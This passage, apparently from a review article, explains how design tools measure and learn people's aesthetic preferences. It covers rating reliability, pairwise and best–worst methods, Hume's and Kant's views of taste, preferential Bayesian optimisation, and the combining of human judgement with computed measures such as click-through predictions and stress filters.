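People also change their own ratings when they see an item again. When Hayashi and colleagues showed some items twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59, so the first predicted only about a third of the variance in the second. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated a set of AI-generated images after six months. Agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Based on only a few examples, the researchers interpreted the changes as refined judgement rather than random noise. Whichever it was, a program that had learned the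 old ratings would get many of the new ones wrong.

### Marks, rankings and pairs

Some of this noise comes from the way a tool asks.

| Method | What the judge does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives each item a mark | Comparability between judges, who use the scale differently |
| Ranking | Puts all the items in order | Ties, and how far apart the items are |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two | Whether either is any good |
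| Best–worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of a small set | Whether any of the set is good |

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared how closely experts agree when they rate paintings and when they compare them in pairs. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, with each expert covering one category of 50 paintings. Every expert used both methods, and the ratings ran from 1 to 5. Agreement was higher for pairs, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Pairs still produced more agreement when both methods used the same number of judgements.

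However, the comparisons could not show how good a painting was, so Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose marks the experts agreed on as fixed points and used the comparisons to order the rest. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) gives a similar reason for choosing marks when testing image models, since a ranking of this year's models can't be compared with a ranking of last year's. *Original art paintings are chosen over their "color-rotated" versions* also points out that a forced choice produces a winner even if the viewer dislikes every option.

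People can often compare two works faster than they can rate one, but a set of works contains many more pairs than individual works. In Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, five participants took an average of 10.71 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.28 seconds to rate one. At those speeds, rating 50 paintings for one quality would take 23 minutes. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs for every 50 paintings, and comparing that many would take 109 minutes. The time saved per judgement also varies with the task. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), judging computer-generated gestures took 25 seconds per pair and 31 seconds per rating. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time among eight people judging captions, who spent much of their time reading.

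Comparisons are not always more consistent than ratings. *CurmElo*, which uses forced choice, cites psychological tests in which forced choices were less biased than rating scales but also less reliable.

Rankings can also be unreliable. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had people rank ten life values, such as tradition and pleasure, twice within minutes. Other participants instead picked the most and least important value from a series of small sets, and their answers were more repeatable. On average, about two of the ten values were never picked as best or worst. A ranking must still place such items, and their positions may be close to arbitrary. The study tested values rather than artworks, but someone ranking nine lamps would probably have the same difficulty with places four to seven.

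The choice of method may hardly matter for group averages. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* found that group attractiveness scores from best–worst choices and from ratings correlated at 0.99. Enough comparisons can even show how strong a preference is. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* estimated, using a simple statistical model of choice, that its participants liked the most popular of a set of paintings 16 times as much as the least popular, but the same model failed for faces.

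### Sixty votes out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people compare two posters and 60 prefer poster A. The standard error of that percentage is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

The approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 50.4% to 69.6%. An exact calculation gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which just includes an even split. The vote is therefore only borderline evidence of a preference for A. With 400 voters and the same 60%, the interval would narrow to about 55% to 65%.

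The calculation assumes that the voters are a random sample of the people whose opinion matters. The same votes from a hundred of the designer's friends would give the same interval, but it would be much less reliable.

Adding voters also doesn't help distinguish private taste from noise. A 60–40 split between posters A and B could mean that 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 are nearly indifferent and each would choose A six times in ten. Asking everyone twice would separate the two cases, because firm voters would all repeat their answer, while only 52% of nearly indifferent voters would (0.6² + 0.4²). A tool should offer both posters if preferences are firm, but it could offer either one if people are nearly indifferent, since few would mind.

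### What else moves a judgement

The wording of the question can shift ratings a great deal. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of their participants to rate as they thought people in general would. Average ratings rose from 3.18 to 3.89 out of 7 for art and from 2.97 to 3.79 for faces, differences of 1.18 and 1.61 standard deviations, which psychologists would call very large. The order of the faces stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups' averages, but the correlation for art was only 0.64. If users of a design tool are asked "Is this a good image?", some of their answers may be about their own taste and others about everybody else's.

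Being told that a work is AI-made can also change its rating. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar found that people valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even if they could not tell it from human work. A test of this effect has to keep the image the same and change only the label, so comparing AI images with human ones does not measure it. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) compared two AI paintings with two human ones, and they averaged 3.3 and 3.2 out of 5, a difference well within chance. The AI painting scored higher in one pair (3.9 against 2.7) and lower in the other (3.0 against 3.4), so the choice of paintings mattered far more than their origin.

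An image can look AI-made even without a label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), raters first scored how AI-made each face looked, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a face as AI-looking only if the whole 95% interval for its average score lay above 60. Without such a check, researchers testing the effect of labels could mistake a dislike of waxy skin for a dislike of AI.

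The order in which designs are shown can affect how people rate them. Judges may rate a plain lamp lower, for example, if they see it straight after a beautiful one. Studies by Hönekopp and by Leder and colleagues showed judges every picture briefly before the rating began so that they could settle on a standard, and Hönekopp also gave each judge a new random order in each session. Random order stops the effect from favouring any particular picture, but the effect still adds noise to the data. A tool that always puts its highest-scoring candidate in the top left corner doesn't randomise the order, so the effect could bias how people judge that candidate.

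Familiarity also influences judgements, so Leder and colleagues chose artworks that lay people did not know. In Hönekopp's racially mixed experiment, judges gave faces of their own race an average of 3.5 out of 7, and judges of other races gave the same faces 3.3. The difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation, suggests how large the effect of familiarity might be, though some or all of it may be favouritism towards one's own group. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* found that people repeated their own ratings more consistently when they knew the faces.

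The evidence on expertise is thinner. *Warm, lively, rough?* compared art history students, who scored 15.5 on a test of art knowledge, with psychology students, who scored 5.2. It calculated a beholder index for each group but had no sound way of testing whether the indices differed. Higashi found that people's self-reported interest in art could not be inferred from their pattern of preferences. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, painting experts agreed with one another quite well, but no lay people judged the same paintings, and some of the experts' agreement may come from similar training.

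### Whose taste should a tool follow?

None of these measurements can settle whether one person's taste is better than another's. One long-standing view is that taste is only personal liking. Someone who calls a lamp beautiful is reporting a pleasure, and can be wrong only about that pleasure. On this view, a tool made for one person should follow only that person's taste. A tool that has to serve many people can only count how many of them like something, which is a fact about the group.

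In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", David Hume accepts that beauty depends on feeling but denies that all feelings are equally good evidence. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and bystanders laugh at both until somebody empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong. Some people notice more than others, and in this case the key proved it. Hume's good judge has sound sense, a delicate palate, practice, wide experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

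A tool built on Hume's view would consult a few well-qualified people rather than a crowd. Wide disagreement among psychology students does not refute this view, because Hume expected most people to judge badly. The right few are hard to find, since most designs offer no independent proof that a judge is right, as the key at the bottom of the cask did in Hume's story. A tool can check judges for consistency. Hayashi and colleagues dropped 16 of their 145 raters for contradicting themselves, giving nearly the same mark to everything or answering too fast. Such checks catch careless judges, but a consistent judge may still notice very little. Hume also allowed that good judges of different ages, temperaments and countries will differ without fault, so even a perfect panel's judgements would partly reflect personal taste.

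Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), separates the agreeable from the beautiful. A person who enjoys Canary wine should say only that it is agreeable to them. A person who calls something beautiful also relies on a feeling, but expects everyone else to agree. Nick Zangwill, in his entry on aesthetic judgement in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, follows Kant in taking the central puzzle to be how a judgement of taste can come from a feeling and still aim to be correct.

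Kant distinguished between demanding that others agree with a judgement of beauty and predicting that they will. Leder and colleagues asked participants to predict what others would like, so the answers don't show what others ought to like. Kant also held that nobody can adopt a judgement of beauty from other people. If a hundred people praise a poem, a reader has reason to look at it again, but their praise can't make the reader find it beautiful. A tool based on these ideas could show users what others chose and explain why, but would have to let them judge for themselves. Its designers would also try to keep price and ownership out of view, since Kant thought that a judgement of beauty should not rest on any interest in having the thing.

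The three views differ in practice when a tool makes something for other people. For a lamp in the user's own bedroom, all three are consistent with accepting the user's choice, though Hume might suggest some practice at judging designs first. For a museum poster, the first view supports surveying visitors, Hume's supports consulting a panel of critics, and Kant's supports leaving the decision to a designer who has looked carefully and is ready to argue for it.

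### What a rating can be used for

A rating most reliably records what one person likes at one moment, which is enough for choosing a lamp to keep. If a tool stores ratings to use later, it should ask people to rate some items twice, because how consistently they rate the same item limits how accurately the tool can predict their ratings.

An average of many ratings can estimate how much a population will like something, if the raters come from that population and the report gives the sample size. It can also show that people like one tool's images more than another's, if the same people judge both sets in random order, without labels, and the sets are typical of each tool's output. It cannot show which image a particular user will prefer. To predict that, the tool needs some of that user's own judgements, though perhaps not many. In Higashi's reanalysis, 20 ratings from a person were enough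 to predict that person's other ratings of artworks noticeably better than the group average did.

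## How does a tool learn one person's taste from a few choices?

Someone who views nine lamps per round and tires after 20 rounds sees at most 180 lamps, out of a practically endless supply. A tool can use those few judgements to fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts, with little compute, how the person would rate candidates they have not seen. The tool can then discard most candidates itself and show the person only the rest.

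### One pick, a hundred scores

Quiroz and colleagues achieved their tenfold cut in evaluations with a very simple surrogate. Their program keeps 100 designs, shows nine and asks only for the best. In their tests each design was a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the program scored every string by its resemblance to the pick:

score = 100 − (number of places where the string differs from the pick)

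A simulated user, rather than a person, always picked the string with the most ones. After 20 picks, the best string had 70 ones on average, compared with about 50 in a random string. A conventional program with a population of ten did about as well, but needed 200 evaluations. Breeding several generations from each pick instead of one raised the result further, to between 75 and 78 ones with five generations.

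These scores measure likeness to the user's pick, not quality. If the pick has 58 ones, a copy of it scores 100, while a perfect string of 100 ones scores only 58. The search improves because breeding keeps producing slightly better strings and the user keeps noticing them.

The program also uses only the latest pick, so a bad one can make the result much worse. Quiroz and colleagues simulated an inconsistent user by adding random errors, with a standard deviation of 2, to the counts of ones. The result fell from 70 to 64 when the program showed its nine highest-scoring strings, but stayed at 66 when it showed nine at random. After a bad pick, the highest-scoring strings all resemble it, whereas a random nine may include something better.

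### A hidden function

Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses all of a person's earlier choices and keeps track of how uncertain each prediction is. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. The tool shows two or more designs and records which one the person prefers.
2. It updates its estimate of how much every possible design would appeal to that person.
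3. It calculates which designs to show next, and returns to step 1.

The method assumes that a single number, *f*(*x*), measures how much each design *x* appeals to this person. Nobody can observe *f* directly, so the tool infers it from choices. The tool starts from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each design an estimated appeal and a standard deviation, and in which similar designs tend to have similar appeal. If the person turns out to like a lamp 40 cm high, the estimate for that lamp rises, the estimate for a 41 cm lamp rises almost as much, and the estimate for a 90 cm lamp hardly changes.

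The tool also needs a rule that connects appeal to choices. Suppose that whenever a person looks at a design, they feel its true appeal plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and choose whichever design feels better. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2σ, so

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = Φ((*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ) / (√2σ))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. With σ = 1, a gap of 0 between two designs gives a 50% chance of choosing *i*, a gap of 1 gives about 76%, and a gap of 2 about 92%. Psychologists know this as the Thurstone–Mosteller law, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on a similar idea.

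One click is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a person prefers either a tall lamp or a short one by a gap of 1, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. If they choose the tall lamp, the probability that they really prefer it rises to 76%. If they choose it again, with an independent error, the probability rises to 91%.

The tool applies the same reasoning to all designs at once, giving more weight to versions of *f* that are smooth and that make the person's actual choices likely. The exact calculation is intractable, so Brochu and colleagues find the most probable *f* and fit a bell curve around it.

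They illustrate this with five choices about a design that has one setting, from 0 to 1. The person preferred 0.2 to 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, preferred 0.35 to 0.5, and preferred 0.8 to 0.7. The value 0.2 looks good, but the person has only compared 0.8 with 0.7, so the best design could be near 0.8.

### Which pair comes next?

The tool could now show designs close to 0.2 to refine a known success, which researchers call exploitation. Or it could show a design at 0.8 to test a part of the range where it has little data, which they call exploration. An acquisition function is a formula that balances the two by scoring each possible question.

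Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, proposed a rule called the expected utility of the best option (EUBO). They devised it for experiments with several measured outcomes, such as car safety tests, but it works equally well for lamps:

EUBO(*x*₁, *x*₂) = E[max{*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)}]

The tool shows the pair whose better member has the highest expected appeal. Suppose lamp A's appeal is known to be exactly 1.0, and the tool has independent estimates of the appeal of three other lamps.

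| Lamp to compare with A | Estimated appeal | Standard deviation | Expected appeal of the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.01 |

Lamp B is probably almost as good as A, but is very unlikely to be much better. Lamp D's estimate is as uncertain as C's, but is so much lower that D has little chance of beating A. The rule therefore pairs A with C, which has a lower estimate than B but a real chance of being much better than A.

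Lin and colleagues proved that if the person never makes a mistake, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the one whose answer most improves the tool's next recommendation. If the person does make mistakes, the answer can be worth up to 0.43σ less than it would be without them. In the lamp example the answer is worth at most 0.20, so with σ = 1 the proof doesn't guarantee that it has any value, and the evidence for the rule comes from simulations.

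*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended the rule to more than two options and compared it with expected improvement, an older rule that scores a design by how far it is likely to exceed the best one so far. Expected improvement did well at first but later stalled, because it avoids showing designs whose appeal is already known, including the favourite that new designs should be compared with. Showing four options at a time instead of two also led to good designs in fewer rounds.

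These simulations ran to 150 questions. The two rules choose similar pairs early on, so someone who stops after 20 answers might not notice which rule the tool uses. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) also found that a variant called IEUBO generally beat EUBO when the simulated answers contained errors, but not when the answers were exact.

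### From two pictures to a slider

Brochu and colleagues tested the method with a "preference gallery", which showed people two images of a material at a time. Five people had to find a given target among 38 materials by repeatedly clicking on the image that looked more like the target. One image was always the current favourite, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing the other.

| How the tool chose the second image | Average clicks to find the target |
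|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 8.56 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 17.87 |
| At random | 18.40 |

Browsing the 38 materials at one new image per click would take about 19 clicks on average, so only expected improvement clearly beat browsing. Pure exploration did badly, perhaps because it kept choosing extreme settings. Somebody who saw all 38 images at once could have pointed to the target, and the researchers acknowledge that the task was unrealistic. The experiment still shows that the choice of question can halve the number of clicks.

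A choice between two images gives the tool at most one bit of information. In 2017, Yuki Koyama and colleagues replaced the pair with a slider that ran from the best design so far to the design with the highest expected improvement, and the person could stop anywhere in between. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) extended the slider to a plane, which the person searches by clicking on a grid of designs and zooming in four times.

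In one demonstration, a user adjusted 12 colour settings of a photograph in four rounds, using 16 clicks on a grid of 25 options. Those clicks convey at most 74 bits, or about six per setting, while one Picbreeder user could supply half a bit per weight. In simulations, the plane needed far fewer rounds than the slider, though each round on the plane takes four clicks.

Other tools use this kind of search once further prompting no longer brings the image closer to what the user wants. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of someone trying to recreate the street where they grew up. That person can still tell which of several new images is closest to their memory, and the tool uses those choices to guide the image model. In tests with 30 users, the method gave promising results compared with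 five alternatives.

### FontCraft

A slider lets a person choose among the options a tool offers, but not suggest a direction of their own or undo an earlier choice. Tatsukawa, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems in *FontCraft*, a tool for people who have never designed a font, partly because earlier research had found that optimisers can weaken designers' sense of agency.

A FontCraft user moves a slider and watches a letter change shape. At any point they can type a description such as "cute and thick", or supply a picture of some lettering or a font file. For a description, the program finds the five most similar fonts in a collection of 1,169 and averages their styles. The next slider then runs from the user's current design to that average. These inputs only determine which styles the slider covers, and the program still infers the user's taste from the point they choose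 on it. The user can also return to an earlier design, which deletes all the choices made since, and can copy a finished style to the other letters.

Ten people without font-design experience tried to match two target fonts by making the letters A, B and C, with up to seven minutes for each font. They did this with FontCraft and with a version that had only the slider. The researchers compared the letters with the targets using DreamSim, a computed measure of visual difference on which lower numbers mean a closer match.

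| | Slider only | FontCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from target, font 1 | 0.1680 | 0.1591 |
| Distance from target, font 2 | 0.1416 | 0.1355 |
| Distance between a person's own letters, font 1 | 0.3303 | 0.2983 |
| Distance between a person's own letters, font 2 | 0.2893 | 0.2793 |

FontCraft's letters were about 5% and 4% closer to the targets. These are small gains from a small study. Ten people took part, but the paper describes the distances as averages over 12 letters by four participants.

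Seven participants were satisfied with their letters, two were neutral and one was not. Eight found text input effective, though several said it helped with broad changes, such as weight or slant, but not with details. Seven praised the history, and one of them said being able to go back made it easier to take risks. The researchers asked only six participants whether they felt a sense of agency, and all six said yes.

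The comparison cannot show which feature helped, because the slider-only version lacked all of them. Its users also had to design each letter separately in the same seven minutes, which alone may explain why their letters matched each other less well. A simulation gives clearer evidence that the references help. Across ten target fonts, searches that started from a description or a similar font ended closer to the target than those that started from a random font.

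### Practising on simulated people

A tool can also start with assumptions about what people tend to want. Quiroz and colleagues describe an earlier system that, in the first rounds, used a model of another user who had made similar choices while it built a model of the new user. This worked when the two users had similar tastes but could hinder the search when they didn't. It also required data from real people, which newer methods avoid by training on simulated users.

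In *PABBO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten the wait between clicks, because a tool that uses a Gaussian process has to redo a slow calculation after every answer. They trained a neural network in advance on many artificial preference functions. They rewarded it for the best design it had shown so far, which taught it to plan for a whole session and not only for the next answer. With a new user, the network uses their past choices to select the next pair without repeating that calculation. It was several orders of magnitude faster than methods based on Gaussian processes, and often more accurate.

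Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, trained an optimiser on simulated typists and then used it to adjust the key size of a virtual-reality keyboard for 12 real people. The simulated typists followed Fitts' law, a formula for how long people take to reach a target of a given size and distance. The new method beat one comparison method in the second and third of ten rounds and another in the third round only. This early lead is useful for people who will soon lose patience, but all three methods performed about equally well from the sixth round, and there was no significant difference between them overall.

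That optimiser aimed for typing speed and accuracy, which a program can measure. Taste has no equivalent of Fitts' law, so a tool's makers would have to decide what range of tastes to simulate. A tool trained on typical tastes would at first show the wrong things to people who, like many of Higashi's art raters, prefer the opposite of what others like.

Liao and colleagues included a safeguard for unusual users. If someone's results would be improbable for a simulated typist, the program gives more weight to expected improvement, which doesn't depend on the simulations. The safeguard worked in simulated tests. In the study with people, it switched on only from the fourth round, after the method had taken its early lead, so that lead isn't evidence that the safeguard works.

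### Is there a fixed taste to find?

Koyama and colleagues state that they assume a person's preferences do not change during the task. If someone prefers a tall lamp to a short one in five comparisons, then prefers the short one in the next five, the model fits all ten answers best by scoring the lamps equally. It therefore treats someone who had a firm preference in every comparison as indifferent between the two.

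People who used FontCraft for more open-ended work did change their minds. The researchers asked some of them to design lettering for a conference logo or a poster. These participants mostly began without a clear idea and took inspiration from what they saw. One noticed that the central line in an "H" had faded by accident, liked the effect and kept it.

FontCraft's history feature is better suited to undoing a mistake than to a change of taste. Going back deletes the newest choices and keeps the oldest, but someone whose taste has changed needs the opposite. They have to use the reset button, which clears everything the tool has learned for that letter.

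A tool could check for a change in taste by repeating an old question. If the gap is 1 and σ is 1, the choice model predicts the same answer both times in 64% of cases. If people give the same answer about that often when the tool repeats a question immediately, but much less often when it repeats the question much later, their taste has probably shifted.

The method also assumes that the design the person wants is somewhere in the space. Koyama and colleagues define the best design as the best one the sliders can reach. FontCraft's users ran into this limit when they could not get straight lines or symmetrical letters. One chose an existing font as a reference, but the program could not reproduce it exactly. More comparisons would not have helped, because they show only which of the available designs the person prefers. Lin and colleagues point out that a search region that is too small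 can exclude good results, while one that is too large wastes questions on irrelevant ones.

Finally, the method treats each choice as a sign of liking, but people may choose for other reasons. A person might choose an ugly lamp because its stem looks promising, just as a Picbreeder user might keep an egg that is starting to look like a teapot. The model would wrongly record this as a liking for ugly lamps. The person also cannot reject both lamps, although Brochu and colleagues mention that an extended model could accept "no preference".

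The main user tests largely avoided these difficulties by giving people a target to match. These tests show that a tool can help a person find something they would recognise, but they are much weaker evidence that it can learn what someone likes when no target exists.

### Who controls the search?

The person answers every question, but the tool chooses the questions, and the interfaces divide that work differently.

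| Interface | What the tool chooses | What the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference gallery | Both images | The better one |
| Line search | Both ends of the slider | A point between them |
| Sequential Gallery | The plane to search | A point on the plane |
| FontCraft | One end of the slider, unless the person supplies a reference | A point on the slider, the reference, and which recent answers to delete |

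In the lamp example, D has about one chance in 44 of being better than A, so it is reasonable for the tool to leave D out. But D's low estimate might come from a single careless click on a similar lamp. Even if the person would love D, they may never see it, so they wouldn't know to object.

The tool may also make the final choice. The method of Astudillo and colleagues recommends the design with the highest estimated appeal in the whole space, even if the person has never seen it. Lin and colleagues simulated users who answered all 75 questions in one early session, and the results did not differ significantly from those of users who answered in three sessions between rounds of experiments. A person could therefore leave after the first session while the model guided the remaining experiments, and return only to choose among the results. However, the simulated users had fixed preferences,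 so later sessions could not reveal a change in taste.

A FontCraft participant said that using only the slider and repeatedly asking for a new one sometimes led to a range that excluded the style they wanted. They recovered by going back through the history, and stressed the importance of adding a reference at the right moment. In a gallery that shows two images and accepts only a click, the participant would have had to choose one and hope for a better pair.

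## How are human and computed evaluations combined?

The tools in the last section learn only what a person likes. But a lamp also has to stay upright, and an advertisement has to bring in customers, so many tools use hybrid evaluation, which combines human judgement with computed measures. When the two conflict, the outcome depends on the rule for combining them, which is usually fixed before the person sees any designs.

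### Three designs, six rules

Suppose a person gives designs A, B and C scores of 9, 6 and 3 out of ten for looks, and a program gives them 2, 6 and 10 for performance.

| Rule | Result | Which evaluation can overrule the other |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice alone | A | Taste always decides |
| Equal-weight sum | C, with 13 against 12 for B and 11 for A | A high score of either kind can outweigh a low score of the other |
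| Performance floor of 5 as a constraint during the search | B | Performance overrules taste below the floor, and taste decides above it |
| The same floor as a filter before the search | B | The same, except that the person can never see A |
| Pareto front, from which the person picks | All three remain | The scores remove only designs that another design beats overall |
| Archive of the best design of each kind | A and C remain, if A is tall and the other two are short | Performance decides within each kind, and the person chooses between kinds |

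B looks like the natural compromise, but no weighted sum makes it the sole winner. If *w* is the weight on the human score and 1 − *w* the weight on performance, the totals are

A: 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*

B: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

C: 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 7*w*

All three designs have a combined score of 6 when *w* is 4/7, or about 57%. C wins at any lower weight, and A wins at any higher weight, so moving the weight from 55% to 60% replaces the best-performing design with the worst-performing one. The scale of the scores also affects the result. If a programmer stretches each set of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a common way to make scores comparable, the three designs tie when the two sets are weighted equally.

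The floor is just as decisive. A floor of 2 or less keeps A available, a floor above 2 and up to 6 leads to B, and a higher floor leaves only C. Whoever sets the weight or the floor shares in the decision, even if they never see the designs. With a floor of 5, a designer could truthfully say they chose B, yet not know that the tool had withheld a design they would have liked much more.

### Adding the scores

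A tool can let the designer set the weights. Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design*, describe a tool called Muse, which keeps a separate statistical model for each source of judgement, such as the designer, a simulator or a language model. It then adds up their predictions:

*f*(*x*) = α₁μ₁(*x*) + α₂μ₂(*x*) + …

Here μ₁(*x*) is the predicted score of design *x* from one source, and α₁ is the weight on that source. Because the models stay separate, the designer can change a weight halfway through without rating anything again. In simulations where the weights changed from 60:40 to 35:65 partway through, this method adapted better than three methods that merged the sources into one model.

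Muse also reports how much the sources disagree, measured by the variance of their predictions. The variance is 12.25 for both A and C and 0 for B, a difference that can't be seen from the totals of 11, 12 and 13. The disagreement score doesn't affect the search, but it can prompt a designer to look again at a design or to trust one source less.

In a demonstration, Muse designed an on-off switch for an app using seven combinations of three sources of evaluation: a student with design experience, a language model, and a formula that predicts visual appeal. Only the run that used the student alone produced everything the student wanted, including a flat green style and a round knob. The formula alone favoured other colours. This is weak evidence against combining sources, because each combination was run only once and the student's own wishes were the standard of success.

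Fernandes Junior and colleagues also asked 15 designers to make charts with Muse, once using only their own judgement and once adding a simulator that predicts where readers will look. The designers' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. In interviews, most preferred having the simulator, often because it gave them confidence. But many did not fully understand what it measured, which makes it hard for them to choose a sensible weight for it.

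### Taste above a floor

Advertisers want banners with a high click-through rate, the share of viewings that lead to a click, but the banner that attracts the most clicks may be ugly or annoying. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for the banner the designer likes best among those whose predicted click-through rate meets a set minimum.

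Iwai and colleagues had reason not to rely on designers to predict clicks. They showed 12 professional designers three sets of three similar banners that had already run online, and asked them to rank each set by expected click-through rate. Only three of the 36 rankings were right, while guessing would get about six right. The designers' own preferences did not correlate positively with the real rates either. Three sets of banners are too few to prove that designers are worse than chance, but these designers showed no skill at the task.

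The system shows two banners at a time and learns from the designer's choices, as in the last section. It also keeps a second statistical model, which estimates the predicted click-through rate of banners it has not yet tested. To choose the next pair, it takes the expected appeal of the better banner (EUBO) and multiplies it by the probability that both banners meet the threshold λ:

EUBOC(*x*₁, *x*₂) = P(*c*(*x*₁) ≥ λ and *c*(*x*₂) ≥ λ) × EUBO(*x*₁, *x*₂)

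where *c* is the predicted click-through rate. To simplify the calculation, the program treats the two banners' chances as independent and multiplies them. Suppose a red banner has a 90% chance of meeting the threshold, and the program could pair it with a blue one or a green one.

| Pair | Expected appeal of the better banner | Chance that both meet the threshold | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 1.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.82 |
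| Red and green | 1.20 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.43 |

Without the constraint, the designer would see the green banner. With it, they see the blue one.

A weakness of the formula is that its ranking can depend on the zero point of the appeal scale, which is arbitrary because choices reveal only differences in appeal. If every appeal were 2 points lower, the designer's preferences would be the same, but the products would be −0.80 for blue and −0.29 for green, so green would rank above blue. When appeals are negative, a smaller probability raises the product by bringing it closer to zero, so the rule can favour pairs that will probably fail.

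The rule nevertheless did well when Iwai and colleagues simulated its use on two artificial problems, in 50 runs of 50 rounds each. It came closer to the best permitted design than choosing pairs at random, ignoring the constraint, or automatically awarding the win when only one design met the constraint. The researchers then simulated a designer recolouring a banner to match a target image. The threshold was the average predicted rate of 1,000 random recolourings, so a banner only had to do as well as a typical random colour scheme. About 90% of the suggestions met this threshold if the program had first analysed 1,000 random recolourings. Without that preparation, the program did no better than the other methods.

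Eleven professional designers then tried the system on two advertisements for fictional products, making 50 choices per advertisement and averaging 4.2 seconds per choice. For one advertisement, the system enforced the threshold and the designers considered only their own taste. For the other, it enforced no threshold and they had to consider both taste and clicks. Seven or nine of the 11 designers answered favourably on each of four questions, including nine on the question about stress. One designer complained that without the threshold, some options were "ridiculously bad", which made the choices trivial. With the threshold, the same designer often hesitated because both options were good.

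That comment suggests that a constraint can give a person more meaningful choices by removing the hopeless ones. The questionnaire is harder to interpret. The designers had less to think about when the system handled the clicks, and that alone could explain the lower stress. The participants came from the advertising group that employs two of the researchers. The products were fictional, so the study could not measure real clicks.

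The designer in this system cannot overrule the click model, even when a banner scores just below the threshold. The prediction might be wrong, but participants had little reason to question it because the researchers had told them the model was validated. One participant looked forward to telling clients that data backed the designs, so the prediction could also influence people who had no part in choosing them.

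### Filtering before anyone chooses

The banner system estimates the constraint as it runs and sometimes shows a design that fails. A filter tests designs in advance and removes all the failures. Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, described the spokes of a car wheel with nine numbers and listed 2,450,000 combinations. Their program rejected spokes that crossed themselves, stuck out past the rim or did not connect to the rest of the wheel, then ran a simplified stress simulation on the others. Only 30,502 designs remained, about one in 80. Both wheels would pass in only about one of every 6,500 random pairs from the full list, so a person comparing unfiltered wheels could waste nearly all their effort.

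Owaki and colleagues then trained a neural network to describe the remaining wheels with five numbers instead of nine. Forty people used a preference-learning tool to match target wheels, and they got closer and saw more workable suggestions with the five numbers than with the original nine. Filtering appears to explain much of the improvement, because in simulations, using fewer numbers without filtering made the results worse.

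The stress test set no upper limit on stress. A design passed if the program could calculate its stress and bending with every number of spokes from five to ten, so a spoke that worked in a five-spoke wheel but not in a ten-spoke one was excluded from both. Owaki and colleagues say that their model is not meant to certify real wheels, but a user who sees only the remaining designs could easily assume that the program had found them strong and the rest unsafe.

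### Picking from a Pareto front

A tool can avoid setting weights or floors by removing a design only if another dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A design with scores of 5 and 5 would be removed because B beats it on both, but A, B and C would all stay. The remaining designs form the Pareto front. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) describes this front as the set of solutions where improving one objective means worsening another, and leaves the designer to pick from it.

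A front can contain many designs, so tools often help people choose among them. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) describes an earlier menu-design tool with a panel for setting weights, which brings back the problem of deciding what the weights should be. It also describes a study that grouped designs with similar scores so that people could choose between greater accuracy and greater efficiency.

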